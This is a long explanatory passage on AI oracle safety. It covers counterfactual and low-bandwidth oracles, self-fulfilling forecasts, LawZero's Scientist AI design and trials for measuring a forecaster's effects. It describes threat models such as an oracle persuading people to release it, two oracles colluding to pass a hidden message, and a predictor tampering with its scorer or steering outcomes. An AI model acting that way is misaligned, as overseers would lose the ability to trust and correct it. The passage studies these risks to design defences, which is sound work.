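The reaction function *f* doesn't appear, because nobody sees the forecasts that are scored. Since *q*₀ doesn't depend on the oracle's answer, the best forecast is *q*₀.

Suppose the newspaper's bank has a 12% chance of a run if no forecast appears. Under ordinary scoring, the oracle did best by forecasting a run with 100% probability. When only hidden forecasts are scored, that forecast has an expected loss of 0.88, compared with 0.11 for an honest forecast of 12%. When the newspaper prints the 12% forecast, readers' reactions lower the chance of a run to 10.9%, so in this case the published forecast is also nearly right.

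Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted a design that would work even with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle. They assumed that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the system, and that release would earn it the maximum reward. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from giving that answer, because its reward is already set to zero by the time anyone reads it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with causal diagrams. When people read the answer, no arrow leads to the reward, and when the oracle can earn a reward, no arrow leads from its answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both an incentive to influence the world and a way to do so.

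Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23, and so on down to 0. If people saw them, each company made 70% of that figure plus 60% of its forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero.

Training only on unseen forecasts did not eliminate the network's error on published ones. A company that would make a profit of 6 without publicity gets a forecast of 6, then makes 7.8 once the forecast is published. Across all 26 companies, even a perfectly trained network would typically miss by about 4.4, compared with an average profit of 12.5 without publicity. A published forecast of 10.5 for that company would have come true, but the training method does not include a search for such fixed points.

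### The cost of waiting

At a 1% hiding rate, a user who asks one question a day produces about one scorable forecast every hundred days, and it can't be scored until the outcome is known. This is very slow compared with how developers train forecasters now. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster on 5,120 questions. Collecting that many hidden forecasts would take about 512,000 questions.

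The live training system that Han and colleagues built asks 500 questions a day, and on average it couldn't retrieve the outcome in time for about 36% of them. With 1% hiding it would collect

500 × 0.01 × 0.64 = 3.2

scored forecasts a day, so 5,120 would take about 1,600 days, or more than four years. Scoring every forecast would take 16 days. Even the 2,100 or so questions that Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used to build their forecasting environment would take nearly two years. Raising the hiding rate to 10% makes all this ten times faster, but it also withholds one answer in ten from the people who asked.

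Turtel and colleagues, like Afifi and colleagues, used questions about events that were already over. A developer could train the oracle on such questions first and use hidden forecasts only to keep it up to date. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) removes the wait altogether by hiding answers only inside the model of the world that the oracle uses for planning. Real users then read every answer, but the answers are only as good as that model's representation of a world in which nobody read them.

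### Hiding as a training method

Unlike hiding forecasts, training on settled events relies on old data, which become less relevant as the world changes, and a model may have learned patterns that held only in those data. To address this, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* continuing to train on a random sample of live cases. In 2019 Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, explained in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the counterfactual oracle amounts to the same thing.

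The oracle answers before the draw decides whether the case becomes training data. If the oracle can't predict the draw, hidden cases can't differ noticeably from the ones people read, and the oracle can't be honest only when it will be scored. It also trains on questions where people would normally have read and acted on the answer. Rubi and Johannes note that this can teach a model something different from what it would learn from historical data, which contain no such cases.

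The method also requires that whoever records the outcome hasn't seen the forecast. Turtel and colleagues met this condition by having a separate, fixed language model look up the outcomes without access to the forecasts. They did not test what happens when people act on a forecaster's answers while the forecaster is still learning.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a short list that people have checked in advance, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of ten companies. A one-word answer is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release the system.

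Suppose the question is which of ten shares will do best next week. The reward could be

(10 − rank) / 9,

which gives 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst, and 0.78 for the one that comes third. However, the answer is public, so it can still fulfil itself. If investors rush to buy whatever the oracle names, and any of the ten would then come first, every answer earns 1 and the reward no longer favours the company with the best prospects. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where the best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing.

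A low-bandwidth oracle can help with questions that have no obvious right answer. Armstrong later offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask either kind of oracle, and his announcement, *Contest*, uses research funding as an example. The user lists the teams, funds the one the oracle names and another picked at random, and compares them a year later. The oracle earns its reward if the user judges that its team did better. The user pays for a randomly chosen team every time, but doesn't have to define success beforehand.

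### One question at a time

Both designs require the oracle to optimize only its reward for the current question, and that reward must be settled before the next question begins. A counterfactual oracle that also optimized for later scores could use an answer people read today to make next month's hidden questions easier. A low-bandwidth oracle could spread a dangerous message over several answers, each harmless by itself.

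Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose a user considers any five-bit answer safe, which allows 32 possibilities, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. The user could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. But if the user can check only the complete answer, both oracles can gain by jointly producing a message that gets them released. To prevent this, the user has to be able to check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

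Krueger and colleagues showed experimentally that rewarding an oracle only for the current question doesn't guarantee that it will optimize for that question alone.

### An answer about a world that never read it

A counterfactual oracle describes what will happen if nobody sees its answer. For some questions that is exactly what the user wants to know. A nurse who asks how likely a patient is to be readmitted needs the risk without the warning, so as to decide whether to follow up. (The hidden warnings have a price here, since at a 1% rate ten patients in every thousand go without one.)

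The same kind of answer can mislead the mayor of the riverside town. If the mayor doesn't see the forecast, the town puts up its flood barriers as usual, so the oracle correctly answers 10% for that case. A mayor who reads the 10% may decide not to put up the barriers, even though the oracle had no incentive to steer anyone.

Asking the oracle about a flood "if we leave the barriers down" helps only if the town sometimes leaves them down when the draw hides the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where the oracle has an incentive to forecast a treatment's success accurately only if doctors try the treatment in hidden cases. Hiding forecasts therefore removes the incentive to influence readers, but a user who wants to compare actions still has to try them.

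### When the hidden answer leaks out

People want answers to important questions, and Rubi and Johannes expect users whose answer is hidden to ask again, perhaps in different words. At a 1% hiding rate, those users have a 99% chance of seeing the second answer. The hidden forecast is then scored against an outcome that occurred after people read a forecast on the same subject, so the oracle's incentive to steer the outcome can return.

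The remedy is to use one draw for all questions on a subject, and to let nobody ask about it again until the outcome is known. This rule is hardest to follow when the stakes are highest. A participant in the contest thread suggested insurance that pays out when the draw hides an answer. It should be cheap because that seldom happens, but it would compensate a fund manager better than a government facing a war.

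Scoring an oracle only on forecasts nobody saw can also fail when two users do it, because people may read one oracle's forecast and change the outcome the other is scored on. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle forecasts a world in which its own answer stays hidden but people read the other company's.

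Suppose that in the bank example, two newspapers each have an oracle whose forecast is hidden by a separate 1% draw, and readers react to whichever forecast they see. When one paper's forecast is hidden, readers nearly always see the other's, so each oracle learns to forecast how people react to its rival's forecast. If both start at 70%, their forecasts gradually rise and settle close to 90%, as a single newspaper's did when it kept correcting itself. With no forecast at all, the chance of a run would be only 12%.

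Neither oracle has chosen 90% to improve its score. But the depositors are no better off for that, and the hiding has achieved very little. (Rubi and Johannes say that such pairs can settle only at fixed points, which isn't quite right. If readers always do the reverse of what they read, so that *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, one oracle can go on forecasting 30% and the other 70%, and each is right whenever its own forecast is hidden.)

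A commenter on Dai's post raised the same problem and hinted at the solution, which is for all the oracles to share one draw. Both newspapers would then go without a forecast on the same days, and both oracles would learn the 12%. Competing companies would have to agree to do this and agree on which questions count as the same. Public prediction markets make this harder, because their prices are forecasts too, and Han and colleagues' system lets its forecasters look them up. Newer proposals haven't solved the problem either. The safety guarantee for the "Scientist AI" in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) covers only a single predictor.

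### Who wrote the text that the oracle predicts?

In several of the contest entries, the oracle would predict text instead of numbers. In one, it would predict the best posts on an AI safety forum in some future period, so that researchers could read them early. In another, it would predict the most useful message its users would send back to themselves after a week.

Other participants worried that, in the world where the answer stays hidden, a hostile AI might take over and write the text the oracle is forecasting. An accurate oracle would reproduce that text, and people would read it in a world where the hostile AI doesn't yet exist. If several oracles cover overlapping periods, one could pass the message to another, so it could come from decades ahead.

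One reply was that the hostile system might see no reason to make an effort in its own world to help a counterpart in a world where the draw came out differently. Other suggestions were to ask only about short periods, to ask about a private forum that is harder to take over, or to stop using oracles for a week whenever the draw hides a one-week forecast. The participant who had raised the objection agreed that this last rule would break the chain of messages, though a single jump of one week would remain possible. The rule suits someone who asks one question a day, but a service that receives 500 a day would hide about five of them daily and would have to shut down permanently.

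How worrying this is depends on what the user asks for. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the danger grows when people request something humans are unlikely to produce. Suppose that there is a one in 10,000 chance that a hostile AI will control the forum next month. A prediction of next month's ordinary posts then carries about that much risk. Now suppose the user asks for next month's post given that it contains a complete solution to AI safety. If people have a one in a million chance of writing such a post, and a hostile AI would fake one half the time, the probability that the hostile AI is the author is

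0.00005 / (0.00005 + 0.000001) = 98%.

The objection matters much less for a user who only wants probabilities. An oracle that rounds its forecasts to whole percentages has 101 possible answers, which leaves little room for a message. Rounding this way combines the two designs with almost no drawback.

### What the trained model learns

The reward formula determines which answers score best, but a model trained with it may follow some other rule that gave the same answers in training. Dai's post lists this among the problems that counterfactual oracles leave unsolved. For example, one model might try to match the recorded outcome, while another might try to get a high score from the scoring machine, by tampering with it if necessary. The two behave identically until the second has an opportunity to tamper.

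In the discussion under the post, some participants thought that gradient descent would remove any tendency to sacrifice the current score for later ones, since each update improves the current score. Others replied that training might more easily produce a model that optimizes for all its future scores. Both sides agreed that population-based training would encourage such long-term aims.

Hiding answers unpredictably offers some protection, because a model that often gives bad answers will also give them when they are hidden and scored. It does little about rare bad answers. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and 1% of answers are hidden, only one question in a million produces an answer that is both dangerous and hidden. Training will hardly ever correct the fault, and people will read 99 of every 100 dangerous answers.

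### Counterfactual, consequence-blind and myopic oracles

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it chooses its forecast without regard to any connection between the forecast and the world. They argue that this is the property that matters and that hiding forecasts is only one way towards it. A myopic oracle considers only the current question.

| Kind of oracle | What it does | What can still go wrong |
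|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Forecasts a world that its answer doesn't reach | It may know how people in the real world will react, and adjust its answer to influence them |
| Consequence-blind | Ignores every effect of its forecast | It may arrive at a harmful fixed point by accident |
| Myopic | Ignores effects on other questions | It may steer the outcome it is forecasting |

Rubi and Johannes illustrate the difference between the first two with someone who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about an imaginary world, but the person may choose an answer to impress their friends in the real one. Similarly, an oracle could forecast a world where nobody reads its answer and still skew that answer so that its real users ask easier questions next time. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it is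 also consequence-blind.

A consequence-blind oracle can still forecast the real world. It might know all about the machine that produces the forecasts without recognising that it is that machine. To forecast the bank's future, it would then have to predict the machine's forecast, which depends on a further prediction. It could end at a fixed point without preferring that point to any other.

Even a myopic oracle may pursue long-term schemes if it treats its choice as evidence of what its copies will choose. It might accept a worse score today because its copies would then probably do the same, and it would gain from their sacrifices.

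They conclude that the safest oracle would be blind to all these connections, but that nobody knows how to train one. They think myopia is probably necessary and may be nearly sufficient, but they know of no way to encourage it in training either, and current methods can't confirm that a model has it.

They assess counterfactual oracles similarly. To rule out drift between several oracles, each would have to forecast a world in which no oracle can exist. Developers can hide one forecast in a hundred and observe the outcome, but they can't observe a world without oracles, so they have no outcomes from such a world to train the oracles on.

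## Training a predictor with no stake in what follows

An oracle that ignored every effect of its forecasts would have no reason to steer events, but Rubi and Johannes knew of no way to train one. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, has since proposed a method. It calls the design Scientist AI, and Bengio and colleagues published the fullest argument for it in July 2026.

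The core of the design is a predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The scaffold, the paper's term for the ordinary code around the predictor, determines what is released.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours before the paper came out, Bengio said that earlier researchers thought the only way to train an oracle was to reward it for good predictions. Such an oracle might lie now to get more computing power, or get rid of people to make the world easier to predict. His account is a little unfair to the earlier work, since a counterfactual oracle gets no reward for forecasts that people read. Unlike LawZero's design, though, a counterfactual oracle needs a steady supply of hidden forecasts.

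### A fixed set of records

LawZero would first collect a dataset and freeze it. Training would then move the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities reached by starting with a broad range of causal explanations and weighing them against every record in the dataset.

Nothing in the scoring, the updates or the choice between saved versions may depend on what happens once people use the answers. This rules out both reinforcement learning on live outcomes and keeping whichever version has the best live score.

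If a website says the Earth is flat, the dataset records that the website said so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true. Only measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs are recorded as plain facts. People often choose their words to influence readers, and a model that imitates them might learn to steer readers too, so LawZero wants the predictor to explain such writing instead of imitating it. The paper lists requirements for converting ordinary text into this form but gives no finished procedure.

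### Publication as part of the question

The predictor still has to account for how readers react to its forecasts, so Bengio and colleagues have it answer questions of the form "how likely is a run if the newspaper prints 90%?" They write the answer as *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)), where *y* is the run, *x* is the context and *q* is the printed forecast.

For the bank, the right answer is *f*(*q*). Because the question fixes the printed forecast, the predictor can't improve its score by choosing one that makes the event more predictable, so it scores best by answering truthfully. Its answer is a conditional forecast, where the action is publishing the printed forecast.

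The scaffold uses these answers to look for a forecast that satisfies the paper's consistency constraint,

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)).

The number the scaffold releases must still be the predictor's answer after the predictor takes the release into account. This is a fixed point, but of the predictor's estimate of the reaction function rather than the true function. If several forecasts qualify, the scaffold chooses between them by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. If none qualifies, it can release the one that comes closest.

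All this depends on the predictor giving good answers about forecasts that nobody has published. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview from March, calls this an open problem. The July paper suggests adding small, deliberate experiments with self-affecting forecasts to the dataset.

Modest errors could greatly change which forecasts seem consistent. In the bank example, suppose the predictor overestimates the chance of a run by six percentage points whatever the newspaper prints. The fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90% all disappear from its answers, and the only forecast that seems consistent is 100%.

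### Withholding an answer

Before releasing a forecast, the scaffold asks the predictor how likely some named harm *H* is if it releases the forecast, and how likely *H* is if it stays silent. It withholds the forecast if

log-odds of *H* after release − log-odds of *H* after silence ≥ α,

where the designers choose α. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.) LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks whether a recipe will produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the recipe's chance of working at 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm, so the user gets no answer.

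For the bank, take a run as the named harm. With no forecast, the chance of a run was 12%.

| Printed forecast | Chance of a run | Odds of a run compared with silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.8 times |
| 60% | 60% | 11 times |
| 90% | 90% | 66 times |

If the designers set α so that no release may double the odds, only the 10% forecast gets through.

Checking each release separately can miss harm that builds up slowly. A thousand releases that each raise the odds of harm by 1% would multiply them by about 21,000 if the increases compounded. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem but only assume that the whole series stays within a second limit.

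They also assume that silence is the cautious option, which isn't always true. In the intensive care unit, where doctors give extra care only if the forecast is above 70%, no forecast is consistent. The closest is exactly 70%, so the fallback rule picks that forecast, as would an oracle that games its score. The patients then get no extra care, and 90% of them die instead of 20%.

Whether the harm check catches this depends on what doctors do without a forecast. If they would give extra care, releasing the 70% forecast multiplies the odds of death by 36, and the scaffold withholds it. If they wouldn't, death is just as likely without the forecast, so the forecast passes. The predictor could avoid the problem by giving a separate forecast for each treatment, but someone would have to ask for them.

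### Swapping equally likely futures

The paper also tries to say precisely what it means to have no preference about the future. Imagine relabelling possible futures so that each one trades places with another that was equally likely at the outset, while the past stays the same. For instance, heads and tails could trade places in every future toss of a fair coin. Call the relabelling σ. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

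*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every such relabelling, provided that the predictor can take both questions.

The Bayesian posterior passes this test. It is the starting probability of *y*, *x* and the data together, divided by the starting probability of *x* and the data. Relabelling changes neither probability, so the posterior stays the same.

A real network would fail the condition while it was still learning, because its errors would be lopsided. The paper therefore applies the condition to the training process, which must treat a predictor and its relabelled twin alike. An objective that rewards outcomes can't do this, because if it rewards a predictor for bringing about heads, it would also have to reward the twin for bringing about tails.

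### A walk that follows its forecast

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the condition with a marker that starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. Once released, a forecast of the chance of a step to the right becomes the true chance if it is between 25% and 75%. A lower forecast makes the true chance 25%, and a higher one makes it 75%. Every forecast from 25% to 75% is therefore correct once released, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another.

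(The printed formula has its inequality the wrong way round. It moves the marker right when a random number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as the forecast, so a 70% forecast would give a 30% chance of a step right, and only 50% could ever be correct. Reversing the sign gives the behaviour that the paper describes.)

Now swap left and right throughout the future. Every sequence of random steps has an equally likely mirror image, so this is a permitted relabelling, as long as the starting assumptions about the released forecasts are symmetric too. If *b*(*z*) is the amount by which the forecast for a step right exceeds 50% at position *z*, a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

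*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*).

This prevents it from steering the marker to +3 from wherever it is. To do that, it would have to push right at both 2 and −2, but pushing right at 2 requires an equal push left at −2.

The paper acknowledges one exception, which is that a predictor can satisfy the symmetry condition and still steer the marker towards zero. It could forecast 25% whenever the marker is right of zero and 75% whenever it is left of zero, which is perfectly symmetric. The marker would then spend a third of its time at zero and 78% of its time within one step of zero, whereas without steering it would typically be about 100 steps away after 10,000 turns. The predictor would have almost complete control of the marker, and every forecast would be exactly right.

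Symmetry also allows a predictor to pull the marker towards +3 when it is on the right and towards −3 when it is on the left. The marker then ends up near one target or the other by chance, but the predictor still keeps it from wandering.

In a second example, the positions lie on a circle, and a random shift after deployment makes every position equally likely, so the predictor can't favour any of them.

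Similar symmetries are hard to find in questions people would ask an oracle. A bank run with a 12% chance has no natural mirror image. One could pair it with a set of calm futures that also has a 12% chance, but the condition covers only questions the predictor can take, and probably nobody could describe that set in a question. Bengio and colleagues say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, but they don't estimate it. For the bank, most of the protection comes from the simpler rule against training on the effects of released forecasts.

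### How unlikely is a dangerous predictor?

The paper's main theorem concerns a network that turns out dangerous by accident. It calls a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, after the harm check, would raise the log-odds of the named harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering at all. At every stage of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised networks are grouped by how well they score. *C* is the most by which training multiplies that share within a group. If at most one network in a million is dangerous in any group, and training makes dangerous networks up to 1,000 times as common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 1,000.

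The proof multiplies the two numbers within each group and averages over the groups. The only hard part is showing that both numbers are small, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

**Are dangerous predictors rare at every score?** Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm would require it to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of networks would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

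The paper says that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because neural networks generalise, so one mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors. The share of networks with that belief might be nearer 1% than 10^−20,000.

Researchers also can't determine whether the assumption is true by sampling random networks, since these almost never score as well as trained ones. The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar scores. Finding many would refute the assumption, but it could still be false if the search found none.

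No training signal rewards harmful effects, so training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if the properties that make a network easy to train also tend to make it dangerous. The paper proposes checking whether measurements available during training, such as gradient size, can distinguish dangerous networks from others with the same score.

The argument is weakest for harms that need only one bad forecast. A single published forecast of 90% can start the bank run, and the harm check would only have to fail once. The argument covers only harms that need many errors or very large ones, so it offers little assurance against a bank run.

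In the interview, Bengio described the remaining risk as "astronomically unlikely". The theorem supports that only if *R* is astronomically small and *C* isn't large enough to offset it.

### What the paper leaves out

The theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by what would really happen. If the data contain no hint that a certain forecast could start a panic, the ideal predictor won't foresee the panic, and neither will the harm check. The paper also excludes

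- honest mistakes from too little data or computing power;
- deliberate misuse;
- questions designed to trick the system;
- data that someone has selected in order to produce a harmful forecast;
- agents built on top of the predictor;
- several predictors that affect one another.

The whole argument proceeds from requirements to conclusions, without evidence from a built system. The authors admit that the symmetry requirement is hard to test from a predictor's answers, and they haven't worked out exactly how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences. The wording of the central claim also varies. On LawZero's website, Bengio and colleagues write that the predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes, but in the version dated 14 July, it "is given no stake", a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

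### The next dataset

A frozen dataset eventually goes out of date, so the paper allows LawZero to add the observed effects of earlier forecasts to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it. No single round of training rewards steering, but the rounds together resemble the repeated retraining that raised the lender's forecasts to 8%.

Much depends on whether the records include the forecasts. A predictor that sees the lender's first two forecasts alongside the default rates that followed can work out how strongly borrowers react. A predictor that sees only the default rates would learn none of this and drift towards 8% as before. (Real records would be messier, because other things also change between rounds.)

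People can also bring back selection between rounds. The paper forbids using the results of deployment to select future predictors, but a company will be tempted to keep a design whose forecasts came true and abandon one whose forecasts embarrassed it. Over many rounds, this would favour designs that make events predictable, even if every training run followed the rules.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to absorb new observations, and that it could benefit from other researchers' work on continual learning, in which a model updates as information arrives. But a system that kept learning from the effects of its own forecasts would no longer have the fixed dataset that the argument relies on.

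### The scaffold steers

A scaffold that reports 10% because reporting 90% would cause a run is steering the outcome. Bengio accepts something close to this. In the interview, he called the harm check "an agentic choice", though one aimed only at avoiding danger.

LawZero's documents differ on how to choose between consistent forecasts. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". The July paper allows the scaffold to select the safer one.

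In the bank example, the July rule is plainly better than choosing the most neutral forecast. Of 10%, 60% and 90%, the most neutral is presumably 60%, because it is closest to an even chance. Forecasting 60% makes a run six times as likely as forecasting 10% does, and 60% is also the fixed point from which small errors grow.

Choosing the forecast with the lower predicted harm is harder to defend in Bengio's example of an election in which voters trust the AI so much that whichever candidate it names will win. If the scaffold names the candidate with the lower predicted harm, the people who wrote the definition of harm have in effect chosen the government. An audit would reveal this, which is an advantage over a preference hidden in a network's weights, but it wouldn't make the choice legitimate. The scaffold would do better to withhold the forecast.

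### Which harm?

Designers have to define the harm that the check should detect. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a rougher definition is enough here, because designers use it only to check for harm and not to train the predictor. But the check detects only what the definition covers. If the defined harm is a bank run, the check will pass a reassuring forecast that persuades people to leave their savings in a failing bank.

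On vague definitions, Bengio argues that if a description of harm has several possible meanings, the predicted risk moves away from zero and the system will probably refuse to answer. This works if the scaffold uses the total risk, but the July paper compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, and vagueness can hide the difference.

Suppose releasing a forecast raises the risk of harm from 1% to 10% on a narrow reading of "harm", which multiplies the odds by 11. On a broad reading, harm is certain whether or not the forecast is released. A predictor that gives each reading a 50% chance will put the risk at 50.5% without release and 55% with it. The odds then rise only 1.2 times, so a check that forbids doubling them would allow the forecast. Running the check separately for each plausible reading would block it.

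### Critics, replies and evidence

In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, some critics argue that the model that best predicts past data may choose its outputs for their effects, because such models are so general. One commenter thought this misdescribed real predictors, which people simply fit to past observations and then extrapolate.

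LawZero replies that a network with hidden aims would have to depart from the honest answers in a coordinated way, which is rare and makes it less accurate. The drop in accuracy may be slight, however. The training loss is an average over many questions, so misleading people on one question in a million barely increases it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that such coordination is rare. The paper also requires training to include plenty of questions about harm, which helps if they resemble the ones that matter later.

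Another objection is that a system will learn less about cause and effect if it never acts. Bengio replied that it can learn from records of what people and other machines did, and that a separate agent could use its probabilities to choose informative experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues add that when two theories fit the data equally well, the system averages them and has no incentive to find out which is right.

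The example of the 200 banks shows a drawback of that restraint. Suppose a predictor gives equal weight to two theories. In one, dividends raise survival from 67% to 80%. In the other, they lower it from 77.5% to 65%, but sound banks pay them more often. The predictor would forecast about 72% survival with or without dividends. That forecast is honest and might stop the regulator from making a serious mistake, but only an experiment would show which policy is better.

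Bengio has described two tests. In one, LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about ten billion parameters, and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. Both would mainly measure honesty and deception. As he described them, neither would include readers who react to the model's forecasts.

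No published experiment appears to have tested consequence-invariant training since the July paper. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described researchers as still building the system. Late that month, LawZero's research page listed one experimental paper, on whether language models can detect disturbances to their internal activations. The page didn't list the July paper either, so it may have been out of date.

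## Testing a deployed advice system for steering and harm

A hospital or lender that already uses an oracle can measure the effects of its forecasts, because people read and react to them. LawZero's planned tests lack such readers. Most organisations check the oracle's track record instead, which is weak evidence about those effects. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can be accurate however its forecasts shape events, even when they change them for the worse.

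### Accurate models that harm patients

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will live another six months, and it treats only patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds the treatment from the people it helped most.

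Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With some made-up survival figures for the example:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 of 100 survive | 40 of 100 survive | 0.60 |
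| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 of 100 survive | 20 of 100 survive | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the AUC improves because the two groups have become easier to tell apart.

The paper's formal result covers a simple case in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one, the model now divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Let *P*₁ be a group's chance of a good outcome with treatment and *P*₀ its chance without. Taking treatment away from a group is harmful exactly when *P*₁ > *P*₀, and starting to treat a group is harmful exactly when *P*₁ < *P*₀. In the paper, a model is self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. If the treatment helps everyone and doctors reserve it for patients with good prospects, the model is always self-fulfilling, and it is also harmful if everyone used to get the treatment.

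The condition doesn't mention how accurate the model was on past data, so a good validation study offers no protection. A change in AUC can mean harm or benefit, depending on what doctors did before:

| Whom doctors now treat | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good prospects | No one | Benefit | Harm |
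| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The paper used simulations, not patient data, and few real hospitals will have treated everyone or no one. Still, the simulations produced harmful models when treatment effects were quite ordinary, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

Calibration is more informative here. The forecast of 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours was right when everyone got radiotherapy, but only 20% of those patients survive now. Retraining would remove this evidence of harm, because the new model would correctly forecast 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group, either the treatment didn't change or the change made no difference to the outcome. So a model that is perfectly calibrated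 before and after deployment has been no use for choosing treatments. The deadly 90% forecast described earlier fits this rule, because it was wrong about patients who got full treatment.

### Errors that raise no alarm

The philosophical paper *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* calls such faults "errors without error signals". In its hypothetical example, police captains receive daily predictions of crime hotspots, and nobody knows that a bug has made the predictions essentially random.

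Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the hotspots, where they record more crime, so the predictions seem right. Captain Rotation shares hotspot duty more evenly among her officers without changing the number on patrol. She finds no more crime in the hotspots than elsewhere and starts asking questions. Captain Avoidance keeps her officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, so few are there to record crime, and she too notices that the predictions fail. Only Captain Deployment misses the bug, because her response made the predictions come true.

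Captain Deployment's extra patrols may have changed the crime figures without changing the amount of crime. The paper gives a similar example of a teacher who marks a pupil's essay generously because she expects the pupil to do well. To guard against this when testing an oracle, someone who hasn't seen the forecast should record the outcome.

A forecast can also block learning without changing the outcome. Suppose a test predicts that a patient in a coma will do badly, doctors withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Even if the patient would have died anyway, the doctors learn nothing about how good the test is, yet after twenty such deaths they may well trust it more. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* treats this loss of learning as the core problem, which exists even when the forecast didn't change who died.

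### Withholding some forecasts at random

The strongest test is to produce every forecast, choose at random which ones people will see, and compare what happens in the two groups. Delaying a forecast also works, as long as it is released after the decision it would have informed.

Suppose 20% of a lender's customers default when staff don't see the oracle's forecasts, and 25% default when they do. To detect a rise of this size, the lender needs about

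*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,100

customers in each group. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the rise (its "power"). Smaller effects need far more data. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% would take about 25,600 customers in each group.

The groups needn't be the same size. If the lender hides 10% of forecasts, it needs about 570 hidden cases out of 5,700. If it hides 1%, it needs about 510 out of 51,000. A counterfactual oracle already hides a few answers for scoring, so it provides this comparison with no extra work.

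Doctors who see forecasts for some of their patients may start to treat the others differently too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster trial, which randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and others none. A cluster trial needs more patients than one that randomizes patients individually, because one doctor's patients tend to have similar outcomes. With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. Detecting the rise from 20% to 25% would then take about 2,200 patients, or 44 doctors, in each group.

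The hidden cases also show how accurate the forecasts are when they can't influence anything. Suppose three newspapers each publish forecasts for many banks like the one described earlier, each with a 12% chance of a run if no forecast appears.

| What the oracle reports | Forecast | Runs when hidden | Runs when published |
|---|---|---|---|
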